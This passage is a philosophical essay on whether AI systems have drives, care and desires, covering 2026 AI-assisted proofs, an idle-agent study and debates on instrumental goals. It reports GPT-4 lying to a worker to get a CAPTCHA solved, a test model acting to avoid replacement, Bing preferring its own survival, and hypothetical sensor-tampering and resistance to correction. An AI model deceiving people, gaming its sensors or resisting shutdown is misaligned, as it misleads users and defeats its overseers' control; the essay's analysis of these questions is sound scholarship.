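In *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak (2026) suggests that one thing still missing might be care. For Spivak, to care about something is to remain answerable to its actual condition, beyond any particular measurement or goal. Spivak imagines a computer in charge of a patient, whose instructions define success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could satisfy them by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would rush to find out how the patient really was.

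Spivak expects that people will eventually build machines that care, perhaps starting with an AI that looks after its own servers. Besides monitoring the servers, the system would have to be bothered by their decline, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. The model with the bank balance fails this test if it can lower its drive by tampering with the temperature sensor. Spivak admits not knowing how to specify what is missing.

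The standard can't be absolute, because people don't always meet it either. Saccharin fools the taste for sugar, and painkillers can relieve the pain of an injury that still needs treatment. Evolution has made bodily signals hard to fool, but not impossible. If that is what separates people from machines, the difference is one of degree, and engineers could reduce it by using several independent sensors that are hard to reach. Boden, Di Paolo and Spivak give no reason why only biology could do this, and Di Paolo and Spivak both say that a machine might.

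### Knowing what matters to someone else

Understanding why something matters can mean knowing why it matters to somebody, or having it matter to oneself. People often have the first without the second. A vet knows why a drying pond matters to the frogs in it, although she loses nothing if it dries up. If the patient with the nodule is an opera singer, the doctor and the model can both point out that removing part of a lung would harm her more than most people. Needs are plausibly required for something to matter to oneself, since one must have something to gain or lose, but they aren't obviously required for knowing what the singer could lose.

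A follower of Haugeland could reply that the vet has needs of her own, so she already knows what it is for something to matter and only has to apply this to frogs, while the model has nothing to start from. If so, the model should misjudge what matters to people in situations unlike any it has read about. If it made such mistakes where people with the same information did not, that would be good evidence for the reply. If it didn't, caring might still explain how people come to understand what matters to each other, as wings explain how birds fly, without being the only way to understand it.

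The computer might correctly represent that the patient is dying and still install the heartbeat device, because its instructions mention only a heartbeat. It would then lack a reason to act on what it knows, which can be disastrous in a hospital but is a different fault from misreading the scan. Similarly, some of Bechara's patients with frontal-lobe damage knew which decks of cards were bad and kept choosing from them.

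An oncologist who has stopped caring about her patients after thirty years can still read their scans, though she may be slower to phone them with the results and less likely to check a slightly odd detail. But she learned to read scans when she did care, so her case, like LD's, can't show that someone could learn to understand without ever caring. Othello-GPT is better evidence because it learned to keep track of a board without having anything to care about, although the board is much simpler than a patient with cancer.

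## How far can AI go on goals that people supply?

Keeping track of an Othello board is easy compared with the mathematics that AI systems did in 2026, when they solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not. In the most famous cases people chose the problem, so the results show how much difficult thinking a system can do on a goal that people supply. We would need other evidence to tell whether a system can choose worthwhile problems itself or would come to want something during a long task.

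### Who chose the problems, and who solved them?

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis states that all the points that matter for the primes lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model.

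Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. For the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a job. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

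Sumner played a similar role to the examiners who kept LD working through his tests. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past an initial doubt that it could make progress, which it may have learned from texts about how hard open problems are. Encouragement can lift a person's spirits, and for the model it at least added text that made continuing more likely than giving up.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards. The centre of the vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

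Rivalry influenced the choice of problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. OpenAI tried its system on several famous problems, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours on the Euler equations, a simpler description of fluids. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes.

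The agents worked in groups that exchanged messages, and they could run code. After 88 hours they had a proof, and another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If all the agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. Each produced 13 million tokens on average. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had used the same broad approach as he and Alpöge had, which almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Even if the agents had been given that approach as a hint, they would have had to turn it into a complete proof.

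Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis long before today's language models existed. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a television channel that his dream was to solve it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. On 20 November 2026, he released a proof he had found with Claude.

He also directed much of the work. He started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. The argument relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, for example, Claude suggested a thousand transformations.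 Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all of it passed an independent check the next day. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime.

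### What the proofs show about drives

These results refute the claim that a system needs biological drives of its own to do difficult thinking. The human partner's drive doesn't fully account for them either. Alpöge's ideas directed the search, and his ambition explains why he and Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis, but not how Claude found steps that Alpöge has yet to master, and Sumner contributed no mathematics.

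Each system that produced the proofs had a goal, which people had supplied, so the proofs don't show that difficult thinking is possible without goals. Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics when he said that language models have no goals. Developers also reward such models during training, for example for correct answers. That training may have given them the persistence that a mathematician gets from ambition or curiosity. Without rewards for finishing hard problems, a model might have stopped long before its 650th idea.

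Human drives also entered through the training data, since many of the mathematicians whose writings the models learned from were curious or ambitious. People's interests determined which problems got so much computing time. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes OpenAI as seeking prestige, and notes that the Navier–Stokes result probably has little practical use. Without that prestige, OpenAI would have had little reason to give 10,000 agents to this problem rather than to an equally hard but obscure one.

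Mathematics is also unusually well suited to supplied goals. A statement in Lean specifies exactly what must be proved, and a computer can check whether a proof succeeds. "Make this town a better place to live" is a supplied goal too, but the system has to work out what counts as better.

### What models do without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each to see what they do when nobody supplies a task. Szeider told each model that it had no external task and could "do what you want". Whenever the model finished a response, the software started it again with its earlier messages and a private note it had written to itself. Each run lasted ten of these cycles. The model could store memories and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply, but it could not act on anything else.

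In each of the 18 runs, the model either gave itself a project and worked through it, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or developed a philosophy of its own nature.

| Model | Runs with projects | Runs with self-experiments | Runs with philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

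In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by reviewing ant colonies from memory. Real ants mark good routes with a chemical trail, and o3 designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad ones. It wrote a program to test the algorithm. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four bugs.

Gemini predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability. It started by reading its own notes instead, and called the failed prediction an "exciting discovery". Claude Opus began with the old puzzle of whether a ship with all its planks replaced is still the same ship, then applied the puzzle to itself.

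Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training on human writing, not from genuine self-awareness. He also suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards completing tasks. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to complete tasks may invent one when nobody gives it any.

The consistency is less impressive because each model had only three runs. GPT-5 ran at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the most likely token, so we would expect its runs to be similar. But the temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok also ran at zero and did something different each time.

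To some extent, people had supplied these models with a goal too. Each model had instructions to choose what to explore, which described it as "designed for continuous exploration". The harness also kept restarting the models; otherwise each would have stopped after one response.

The patients who had lost their drive did worst when they had to decide for themselves what to think about, whereas the models in this study needed only a vague invitation to pick a topic and stay with it for ten cycles. Picking a topic therefore doesn't require a biological drive at the time. But it's doubtful that the models had goals of their own. One GPT-5 run designed artefacts, while another built a system for managing knowledge. Their style of working carried over between runs, but that is more like a temperament than a goal.

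### Choosing a problem worth solving

Picking a topic is easier than picking a good one. Einstein and Infeld wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, which bears on whether AI systems are creative. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) think agents built on language models are already creative to some degree, if creativity means making things that are new, surprising and valuable. They think the agents fall short if creativity also depends on how and why someone makes those things.

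Franceschelli and Musolesi think one thing the agents lack is intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The agents "work only on external inputs". Franceschelli and Musolesi cite research in which people found more creative solutions when the task interested them or when they had discovered the problem themselves. In a 1985 experiment, for example, the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked writers to compose short poems. Those who had just been thinking about external reasons for writing, such as money, wrote less creative poems.

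This research is about people, and interest may help people partly by keeping them working on a problem after a bored person would have stopped. A system that will try 650 ideas on request may not need interest to keep going. It is harder to see what would replace interest when nobody has asked a question and the system has to decide which one deserves attention.

Claude's August result is a modest counterexample to the claim that agents work only on problems people give them. Sumner hadn't asked for a better estimate of how many zeros lie on the line. Claude found one while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis, and mathematicians often come across new problems the same way. Still, Claude was studying zeros only because Sumner had directed it to.

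Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that agents can combine familiar ideas and explore the possibilities of an existing field, but cannot yet transform a field by changing its basic assumptions, as the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did. They wrote in April 2026, before the year's biggest proofs. The August result does combine earlier mathematicians' work. The November proof is harder to classify, because it made Stepanov's method work where an essential part had seemed to be missing, and Alpöge came up with the substitute. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that nobody has a good test for this kind of creativity.

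They are not sure that engineers should try to give AI real intrinsic motivation. An agent that chose tasks because it enjoyed them might choose useless ones or escape human control.

### A chatbot with needs built in

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes giving a conversational system lasting motives. The design tracks several "needs", such as being competent, reducing uncertainty, staying on good terms with the user, keeping within legitimate bounds and caring for the user. Each need has a target range, as body temperature does. The system tries to keep each need within its range rather than satisfy it as much as possible, so it shouldn't keep comforting someone who is already content.

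The further a need is from its target, the stronger the urge to meet it:

urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

Here φ is a curve that converts the gap into urgency. Mikeda and Goertzel call the subtracted quantity a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is the current level, because otherwise a larger deficit would weaken the urge. They suggest an S-shaped curve, so that small gaps produce little urgency and large ones produce a lot. On one such curve, gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give urgencies of about 0.05, 0.27 and 0.95.

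Suppose a woman asks for help with a spreadsheet and mentions that her father died last week. This widens the gap for caring. The resulting urges set the system's general manner, such as how quickly it responds and how much detail it considers, before it interprets the situation. It then lists and scores possible actions, such as answering, asking a question, sympathising or staying silent. A strong urge favours a fast decision based on the most pressing need, while a weaker one leaves time to weigh all the goals. The system then puts the chosen action into words, checks how the outcome affected its needs and learns from it.

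Mikeda and Goertzel apply the same design to a companion for reflective conversation and to a research assistant. The two differ in how much weight they give each need. Either would come closer to having goals of its own than the models in Szeider's study, because its concern for users would last from one task to the next without anyone supplying it again. The designers would have chosen that concern for the system, but people don't choose their basic drives, such as hunger, either.

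Most of these "needs" are not strictly needs, because a chatbot on bad terms with its user will run as well as before. They could still act like drives, because they rise and fall with the situation and push the system towards particular actions.

### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

AI systems may develop motives even if engineers don't deliberately build them in. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system skilled at long tasks will also want things. By "wanting" they mean only that the system brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

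Suppose a charity asks an AI system to open a clinic in a remote valley within a year. The council refuses a permit, a supplier goes bankrupt, and a flood washes away the road. The system can't plan for every such setback in advance. If each week could bring any one of three surprises, a plan for just the first 20 weeks would need about 3.5 billion branches. The system therefore has to notice each problem, find a way round it and return to the task of opening the clinic. If it switched to a new aim after every surprise, the clinic would never open. On this argument, repeatedly returning to the same target is the same thing as wanting it, so a system can't acquire this skill without coming to want things.

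The argument is more worrying if an AI's goal can differ from the one people had in mind. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it did so through desires for things like sex and good food, and people later invented contraception, which let them have sex without having children. Training might similarly produce a system that is very good at overcoming obstacles but pursues something its developers never intended. Such a system would treat their attempts to correct it as another obstacle to overcome.

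The first part of the argument is nearly true by definition. "Want" here means roughly what Rosenblueth and colleagues called purpose, and a system that gets clinics open despite floods has a purpose in that sense. OpenAI's agents had one too while they worked on Navier–Stokes. But such a want may last only as long as the task. If the charity had asked for a school, the same system would have worked just as persistently to open one.

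Critics therefore reply that people can control wants of this kind by changing the instruction. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. The dangerous kind of want would stay the same whatever the instruction said, and the system in the clinic example doesn't need one. Whether training produces such wants anyway depends on how training works, not on how wanting is defined.

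### Can a whole pursue an aim that none of its parts wants?

Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that even the largest projects don't require a machine with lasting aims. Organisations already have different people draw up plans, choose among them, carry out limited tasks and check the results. AI systems could fill many of these roles. One model could suggest ways to reach the valley without a road, and the charity's managers could choose one. A second model could hire the boats, and a third could compare progress with the schedule. Each model would do its job when asked and then stop.

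Drexler calls this willingness to work on request "responsive agency" and thinks training produces it by default. Evolution selected among whole organisms, and those that failed to stay alive left no descendants. Training adjusts a model's weights to make it better at tasks, and the objective doesn't include the model's survival. Drexler compares the result to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful rather than to survive in the wild.

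The division of labour shows that a long project doesn't need a single machine that wants it to succeed. The combination of models, managers and records still wants the clinic to open in the behavioural sense, just as a company can want a bigger market share even if most of its employees don't care. The managers can drop the project as long as they make the decisions.

But consulting managers takes time, and a charity in a hurry might let a model choose the plans too. Together, the models would then keep working toward the clinic with no person in charge, even though each one only responded to requests. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends more on who makes the choices than on whether any one model has goals of its own.

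### Would a system protect itself in order to finish?

A system that pursues a goal for long enough may have a reason to avoid being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. On this view, the agent would try to survive even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

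Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called this a very old argument that rests on a mistaken idea of how intelligence works. If you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't try to acquire all the world's resources or do everything they can to make sure nobody stops them.

Coffee is a convenient example for Mitchell because fetching it takes only a few minutes. Suppose the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of being switched off in any given hour. A ten-minute task will then fail for this reason about once in 6,000 attempts, so guarding against it is hardly worthwhile. But a task that needs a year of uninterrupted work will almost never be finished. An agent that cared only about finishing such a task would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

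Mitchell's point about people still holds for long tasks, though for a different reason. A woman who has spent a year setting up a clinic will normally stop if the charity cancels it, because she cares about other things, including the charity's right to decide. Hinton's conclusion holds only if the agent has no other aim that outweighs finishing. Telling an AI system to open the clinic "unless we tell you to stop" would make stopping on request part of the task, provided its training had made it follow such instructions reliably.

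Drexler adds that survival becomes a subgoal only for a system that acts on a final goal, not for one that only reasons about it. A model may correctly answer that being switched off would prevent it from finishing, and then do nothing to avoid the shutdown. The goal also may not depend on a particular agent's survival. Any one of the 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes could probably have stopped without putting the proof at risk.

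In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a test in which a model seemed to act to avoid being replaced, and he concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Researchers have reported similar behaviour in other tests, but people disagree about how much the models' instructions caused it. According to Quanta Magazine's essay, the model in one test was told to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Hinton said he had relied on a different account, published by Anthropic.

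Behaviour that follows such instructions is poor evidence of a survival instinct. It fits Hinton's argument about subgoals better, since the model had a goal that its replacement would have defeated. But telling a model that nothing else matters also rules out other considerations that might have led it to accept replacement, so the test is little guide to ordinary use. Drexler suggests that such behaviour may also come from training, because models learn from the writings of people who value their own lives and may reproduce that pattern in situations like those where a person would fight to survive.

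None of the models in Szeider's study tried to continue past the end of its session, asked for more capabilities or complained about its limits. They couldn't copy themselves, but they could have asked the operator for more time. Hinton's argument gives no reason to expect that they would, because they had no fixed task that ending the session would interrupt. If survival is only a subgoal, it should disappear along with the goal it serves, whereas a living thing, in Di Paolo's view, cares about surviving before it cares about any task.

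## Do language models have desires?

Some AI safety researchers use "want" in a thin sense, in which a system wants to open a clinic if it keeps finding new ways to do so. Whether the system has a desire, as a person does, depends on what desires are. Representationalists think a desire is an inner state that represents an outcome and helps cause behaviour aimed at that outcome. Interpretationists think a desire is a pattern in behaviour that other people can use to make predictions.

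### Inner states and patterns of behaviour

Suppose a woman wants a window seat on a train. According to a representationalist, something in her brain represents her sitting by the window, and this state, together with her belief that window seats sell out, causes her to book early. An interpretationist thinks that wanting the seat is simply being disposed to do things like book early, board first and ask a man to move his bag. On this view, any machinery that produces these dispositions is enough for the desire, whether or not it is alive.

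Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If the woman boards at the front of the train, she may want a window seat and believe the front carriage is empty, or she may want to get off quickly and believe the exit is at that end. That single action can't show which explanation is right, but it might become clear from what she does if the front carriage turns out to be full.

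Representationalists can look for desires inside a language model. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, suggests looking for a part of the system's state that is independent of what it has observed but informative about what it will do. The hiker's thirst, unlike her belief that there is a spring to the north, doesn't depend on the map she has read, but it helps to predict that she will walk north. The definition is a little too strict for people, who may want cake only after seeing it.

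A model may also represent a desire without having it. Andreas argues that models trained on text come to represent what the writers believed and wanted. A novelist likewise keeps track of a fictional murderer's desires without sharing them. And a state that registers the value of an outcome may have no influence on action, as in the patients whose skin responded to money but who squeezed no harder to win it. A representationalist would therefore have to show that the state directs the model's own actions.

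### Predicting a chess computer

Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, described three ways of predicting what something will do. Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains them with Dennett's example of a chess computer. Suppose you are playing against one and have left your queen undefended.

| Stance | How you treat the computer | What you can predict during the game |
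|---|---|---|
| Physical | As circuits that obey the laws of physics | Almost nothing, because the calculation is far too long |
| Design | As a machine built to play chess | That it will make a legal and probably good move |
| Intentional | As a player that knows the position and wants to win | That it will take your queen |

Dennett held that a system really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if attributing them, which he called taking the intentional stance, gives us a lot of predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get another way. They don't have to be written anywhere in its circuits. He also warned against attributing more than the predictions require. We may treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but it has no desires about rooms, because it can't distinguish a room from an oven.

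The pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it, so desires aren't a matter of opinion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) compares it to a "glider" in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a group of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who spots it can predict that it will be 25 squares further on after 100 steps, without calculating what each cell does.

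*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a "quasi-desire". When a model helps someone with a puzzle, it is natural to interpret it as wanting to solve the puzzle. Chalmers notes that most philosophers don't accept that being interpretable in this way is enough for a real desire. He therefore calls the model's apparent desire a quasi-desire, which leaves open whether it is also a real one.

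Congdon objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, would then have a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon adds that the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Dennett's condition helps distinguish the two. Attributing a desire to ELIZA adds nothing, because anyone who has read its short list of rules can predict its replies exactly, whereas nobody can predict a language model's replies by reading its weights.

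### Frankish's chat game

Frankish adopts the theory most favourable to language models to see how much it allows them. He asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It also said that he wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author had married should go there.

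Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. If the conversation had been in a language we couldn't read, we could have predicted that the replies would be appropriate, but not what they would be. The model was unreliable and gave Paris as the answer in another trial, but by this test it had millions of beliefs.

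Beliefs alone don't lead to action, so Frankish asks what the model wants. Dennett's method is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. We expect a dehydrated animal to want water. People want to inform, warn and persuade each other because they are social creatures who can't meet their needs alone. A language model has no needs that communication could serve, so Frankish concludes that we have no grounds for thinking it wants to tell us things.

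That leaves a system that acts on its beliefs without wanting anything, which makes no sense on Dennett's theory. Frankish resolves this by returning to the chess computer. It doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, so the simplest desire to attribute to it is a desire to play chess. He argues that a language model likewise wants to play the "chat game".

This game has one player, the model, which receives text from an unknown source and must produce responses that are cooperative by human standards. Frankish takes these standards from Grice, who held that a response should be informative enough, true or well supported, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules for a session. A request for a story suspends the rule about truth, and a request for verse changes the rule about clarity. The model wants other things, such as to produce a particular sentence, only as a means of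 playing the game.

On this view, a model that writes "Your hat is on fire" is making a move in a game rather than warning anybody. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal ("conative" means to do with wanting and striving).

He considers whether the game might instead be predicting the next word. But predicting the answers about Balzac that way would require attributing very detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be no easier than using the design stance. He also asks why we shouldn't say that people are only playing the chat game. He admits that this might predict what people say just as well if we looked only at their words. But what people say also fits with what else they do, as when someone who says she is thirsty walks to the tap.

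The argument depends less on needs than it seems to. The chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish grants it a desire to play chess. If a machine can want to play chess because people built it to, then a model could want to inform people because its training rewarded informative answers. The argument excludes the desire to inform on grounds of economy, since the desire to play the chat game predicts the same replies. This is reasonable for a chatbot that only exchanges text, but it depends on there being no other behavior to predict.

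### Does a coding agent only want to chat?

Later systems can also carry out tasks. A coding agent, for example, is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Suppose a user asks one to fix ticket software that overcharges children. The agent searches the files, corrects the age check and runs the tests. The tests show that pensioners now travel free by mistake, so it fixes that too and reruns them. The user sees none of this until the final message.

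If we suppose that the agent wants to play the chat game, we can predict that its final message will be relevant and clear, but we can predict very little about what it will do after a failed test. If we suppose that it wants the fares to be right, we can predict that it will look for the new mistake and try again. Frankish credits people with more than a wish to chat because their words fit with a range of other actions. The agent's words do too, so by his standard we have a reason to think it wants the fares to be right.

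Frankish could extend the game to include editing files, and treat the correct fares as a means of playing it well. But then we would base nearly all our predictions on the desire for correct fares rather than the desire to play. Similarly, it might be true that an electrician wants only to do her job, but knowing that wouldn't tell us which wire she will check next.

Training has also changed. Frankish describes training on human feedback as practice at the chat game, which is fair when people are rating replies. But an automatic check of a program rewards the model if the program works, even if the message that comes with it is uncooperative. This makes it more likely that the most useful way to predict the model's behavior refers to working programs, though it doesn't prove that the model wants them.

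One early case did not fit the chat game well. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to write out its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

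The model's lie to the worker broke the chat game's rule about truth, and nobody had asked for fiction, so wanting the CAPTCHA solved explains the lie much better than playing the game does. Millière and Buckner see a limited analogue of a communicative intention here, because the model formed a sub-goal, deceiving the worker, to reach a goal that people had given it. This was only one test, and the model produced its reasoning because someone prompted it to. But the result counts against the idea that a system without needs can't try to produce an effect on a hearer.

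Frankish's verdict is therefore too strong for systems like these, but it is partly right. The coding agent wants the fares to be right only because a user asked, and if the user cancels the job, nothing in its situation gives it a reason to continue. A passenger who has to pay the fares may still want them to be right.

Frankish also compares language models to a penthouse with no floors beneath it. People reason explicitly with the help of older abilities, which direct that reasoning towards what they need. He thinks models only mimic such reasoning, and recommends that anyone who wants to build general intelligence start with social robots that have needs and goals, and add language later. Mimicry doesn't describe the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 well, since there were no human proofs to copy. His point about direction is more convincing, because people still chose the most famous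 of the problems these systems solved.

### Representing the world and acting on it

Goldstein and Levinstein, who draw on the Othello experiment, think language models clearly represent the world, and they answer three sceptical arguments against this.

One objection to the claim that language models represent the world is that models trained on text have no contact with things like cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats affect the model through what people write about them, much as externalists argue about words. Representing something also doesn't always require being caused by it. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm didn't move the needle, because a fall in air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's movement.

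Another argument is that models learn only to predict words, but representing the world can be a means of doing that, for instance when the text is a physics book. Sceptics also say that models merely memorise. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. With more training, it developed a general method and then discarded the memorised answers.

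These replies don't show that models want anything, because something can represent the world without having desires, as a barometer represents storms. Goldstein and Levinstein look for evidence of desires in what models do.

They don't think being limited to text is an obstacle, since a person who could act only by typing would still have desires. They discuss an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The model they call ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played as responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it accepted a smaller share as responder if it had already played as proposer.

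They take such behaviour to suggest that models can plan around other players, but it is weaker evidence of what the models wanted. A player might offer more because she wants to be fair, because she fears a rejection, or because she has read that people do this. To tell which motive a model has, on Stalnaker's definition, we would need to see what it does when these motives call for different offers.

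Coding agents are better evidence, because they pursue one outcome over many steps and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user's request and a plan to do it. They then list three complications.

The agent gets its goals from the user, usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and may have come out of training with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. The outside origin of its goals is the weakest reason to deny that it has desires, because Stalnaker's definition doesn't depend on where a desire came from, and people acquire desires from parents and advertisers. Short duration isn't decisive either, since a ten-minute craving for chips is still a desire.

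The patchwork of influences on an agent's behavior is a more serious problem. If pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request each push the agent in a different direction, and a small change in wording decides which prevails, attributing a desire to the agent will not help anyone predict what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

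They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another was writing the day before. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. Separate agents fit the evidence more easily. Almost anything a model does could count as an attempt to please someone, so the hypothesis that it wants to please the user needs a risky prediction, for example that the model will endorse a user's mistake even when it has represented the right answer.

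There is some evidence that language models' preferences are stable across sessions. Daily Nous (2025) quotes Anthropic's welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, which found consistent preferences in several kinds of test. Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real-world harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Because this pattern held across different tests, it is harder to attribute to the wording of one prompt.

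Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires. They expect representationalists to find out sooner, because researchers can inspect every number inside a network, whereas interpretationists have less behaviour to go on than they do with people. Friedman and Duede are less optimistic, arguing in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a 2026 draft, that the methods for finding inner states such as desires are too fragile to replace evidence from behaviour.

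### Desires that belong to a character

In 2023 a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about a choice between his survival and its own, and it said it would probably choose its own. Like Drexler, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, trace such remarks to the training text, but they add that the model is playing a character. They argue that the model has no goals of its own, even when the character appears to want something, and that there is no true self behind the characters it plays.

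They add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose you ask it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. At the end it names one that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it hadn't chosen one at the start. A model could avoid this by writing the object down in hidden notes.

We can check desires in a similar way. If a chatbot says that it longs to see the sea, we can regenerate the reply several times. If it longs for the mountains on the second attempt, the first reply did not reflect a stable desire. Shanahan and colleagues point out that when a chatbot expresses a wish to survive, it also isn't clear what would have to survive. The character might try to protect the computers it runs on, the program that serves all its users, or only the copy in this conversation.

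A role-played desire can still cause harm. If a chatbot with access to email plays a swindler and a user sends it money, the user loses that money. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a system can affect the world, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that acts for itself becomes "a little moot". They were writing mainly about models that had only been pretrained, and they say that further training may blur the line between the model and its characters. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan allows that talk of goals and intentions becomes somewhat more appropriate as conversational systems gain abilities.

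Keeling and Street argue that the character can really have desires, if interpretationism is true. They first describe a character that doesn't have them. Roberta is playing a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons with Callum. Callum can use the queen's desire for order at court to predict what she will do. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire to keep the game going and her beliefs about the queen. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when she drops the role to argue about the rules, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind too.

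They argue that with a language model, nobody corresponds to Roberta. They cite evidence that, outside conversations, even fully trained models produce text that no set of beliefs and desires would explain. But the character isn't just in the user's imagination, since two users who disagree about what a chatbot wants can make predictions and see who is right. This makes it different from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because a second castaway would have no reason to agree with the first about what Wilson wants.

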